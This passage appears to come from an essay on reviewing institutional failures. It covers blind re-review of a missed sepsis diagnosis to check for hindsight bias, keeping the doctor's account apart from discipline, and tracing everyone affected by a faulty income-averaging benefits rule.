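Everyone now knows that the patient had sepsis, which makes the diagnosis look easier than it was. To check for hindsight, the reviewers can give ten doctors from another hospital the same information, including the misleading 7%, without telling them the outcome. If seven of them also diagnose a virus, retraining this doctor won't protect the next patient. If nine order antibiotics, she has more to explain. Ten opinions give only a rough answer, and doctors reading at a desk have more time than she had.

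The same fault affected every weekend patient whose score lacked a blood result, so the hospital should trace those patients as it would after suspending the alert.

**Keeping the consequences separate.** Before the doctor gives her account, she needs to know whether the people deciding on compensation or discipline will see it. The hospital can't promise her complete secrecy, because a court may demand documents, but it can refuse to start disciplinary proceedings merely because she was the last to see the patient. Each person named in the table then gets a deadline for the change they have to make, and the internal auditor later checks whether they made it.

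For a benefits rule like income averaging, the city should start with the rule, stop collecting the money and find everyone whose debt depended on the average. Then it can trace who approved the rule, who received warnings and who decided to keep using it. If it starts with individual claimants, it will spend months correcting cases one at a time while the software produces more of them.
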